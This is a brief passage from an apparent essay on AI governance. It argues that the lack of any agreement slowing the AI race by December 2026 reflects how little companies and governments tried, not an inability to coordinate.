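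By December 2026 no agreement had slowed the race, but the companies and governments with the power to make one had barely tried. The popular version of the claim, that the world can't coordinate at all, therefore does not follow from this evidence.
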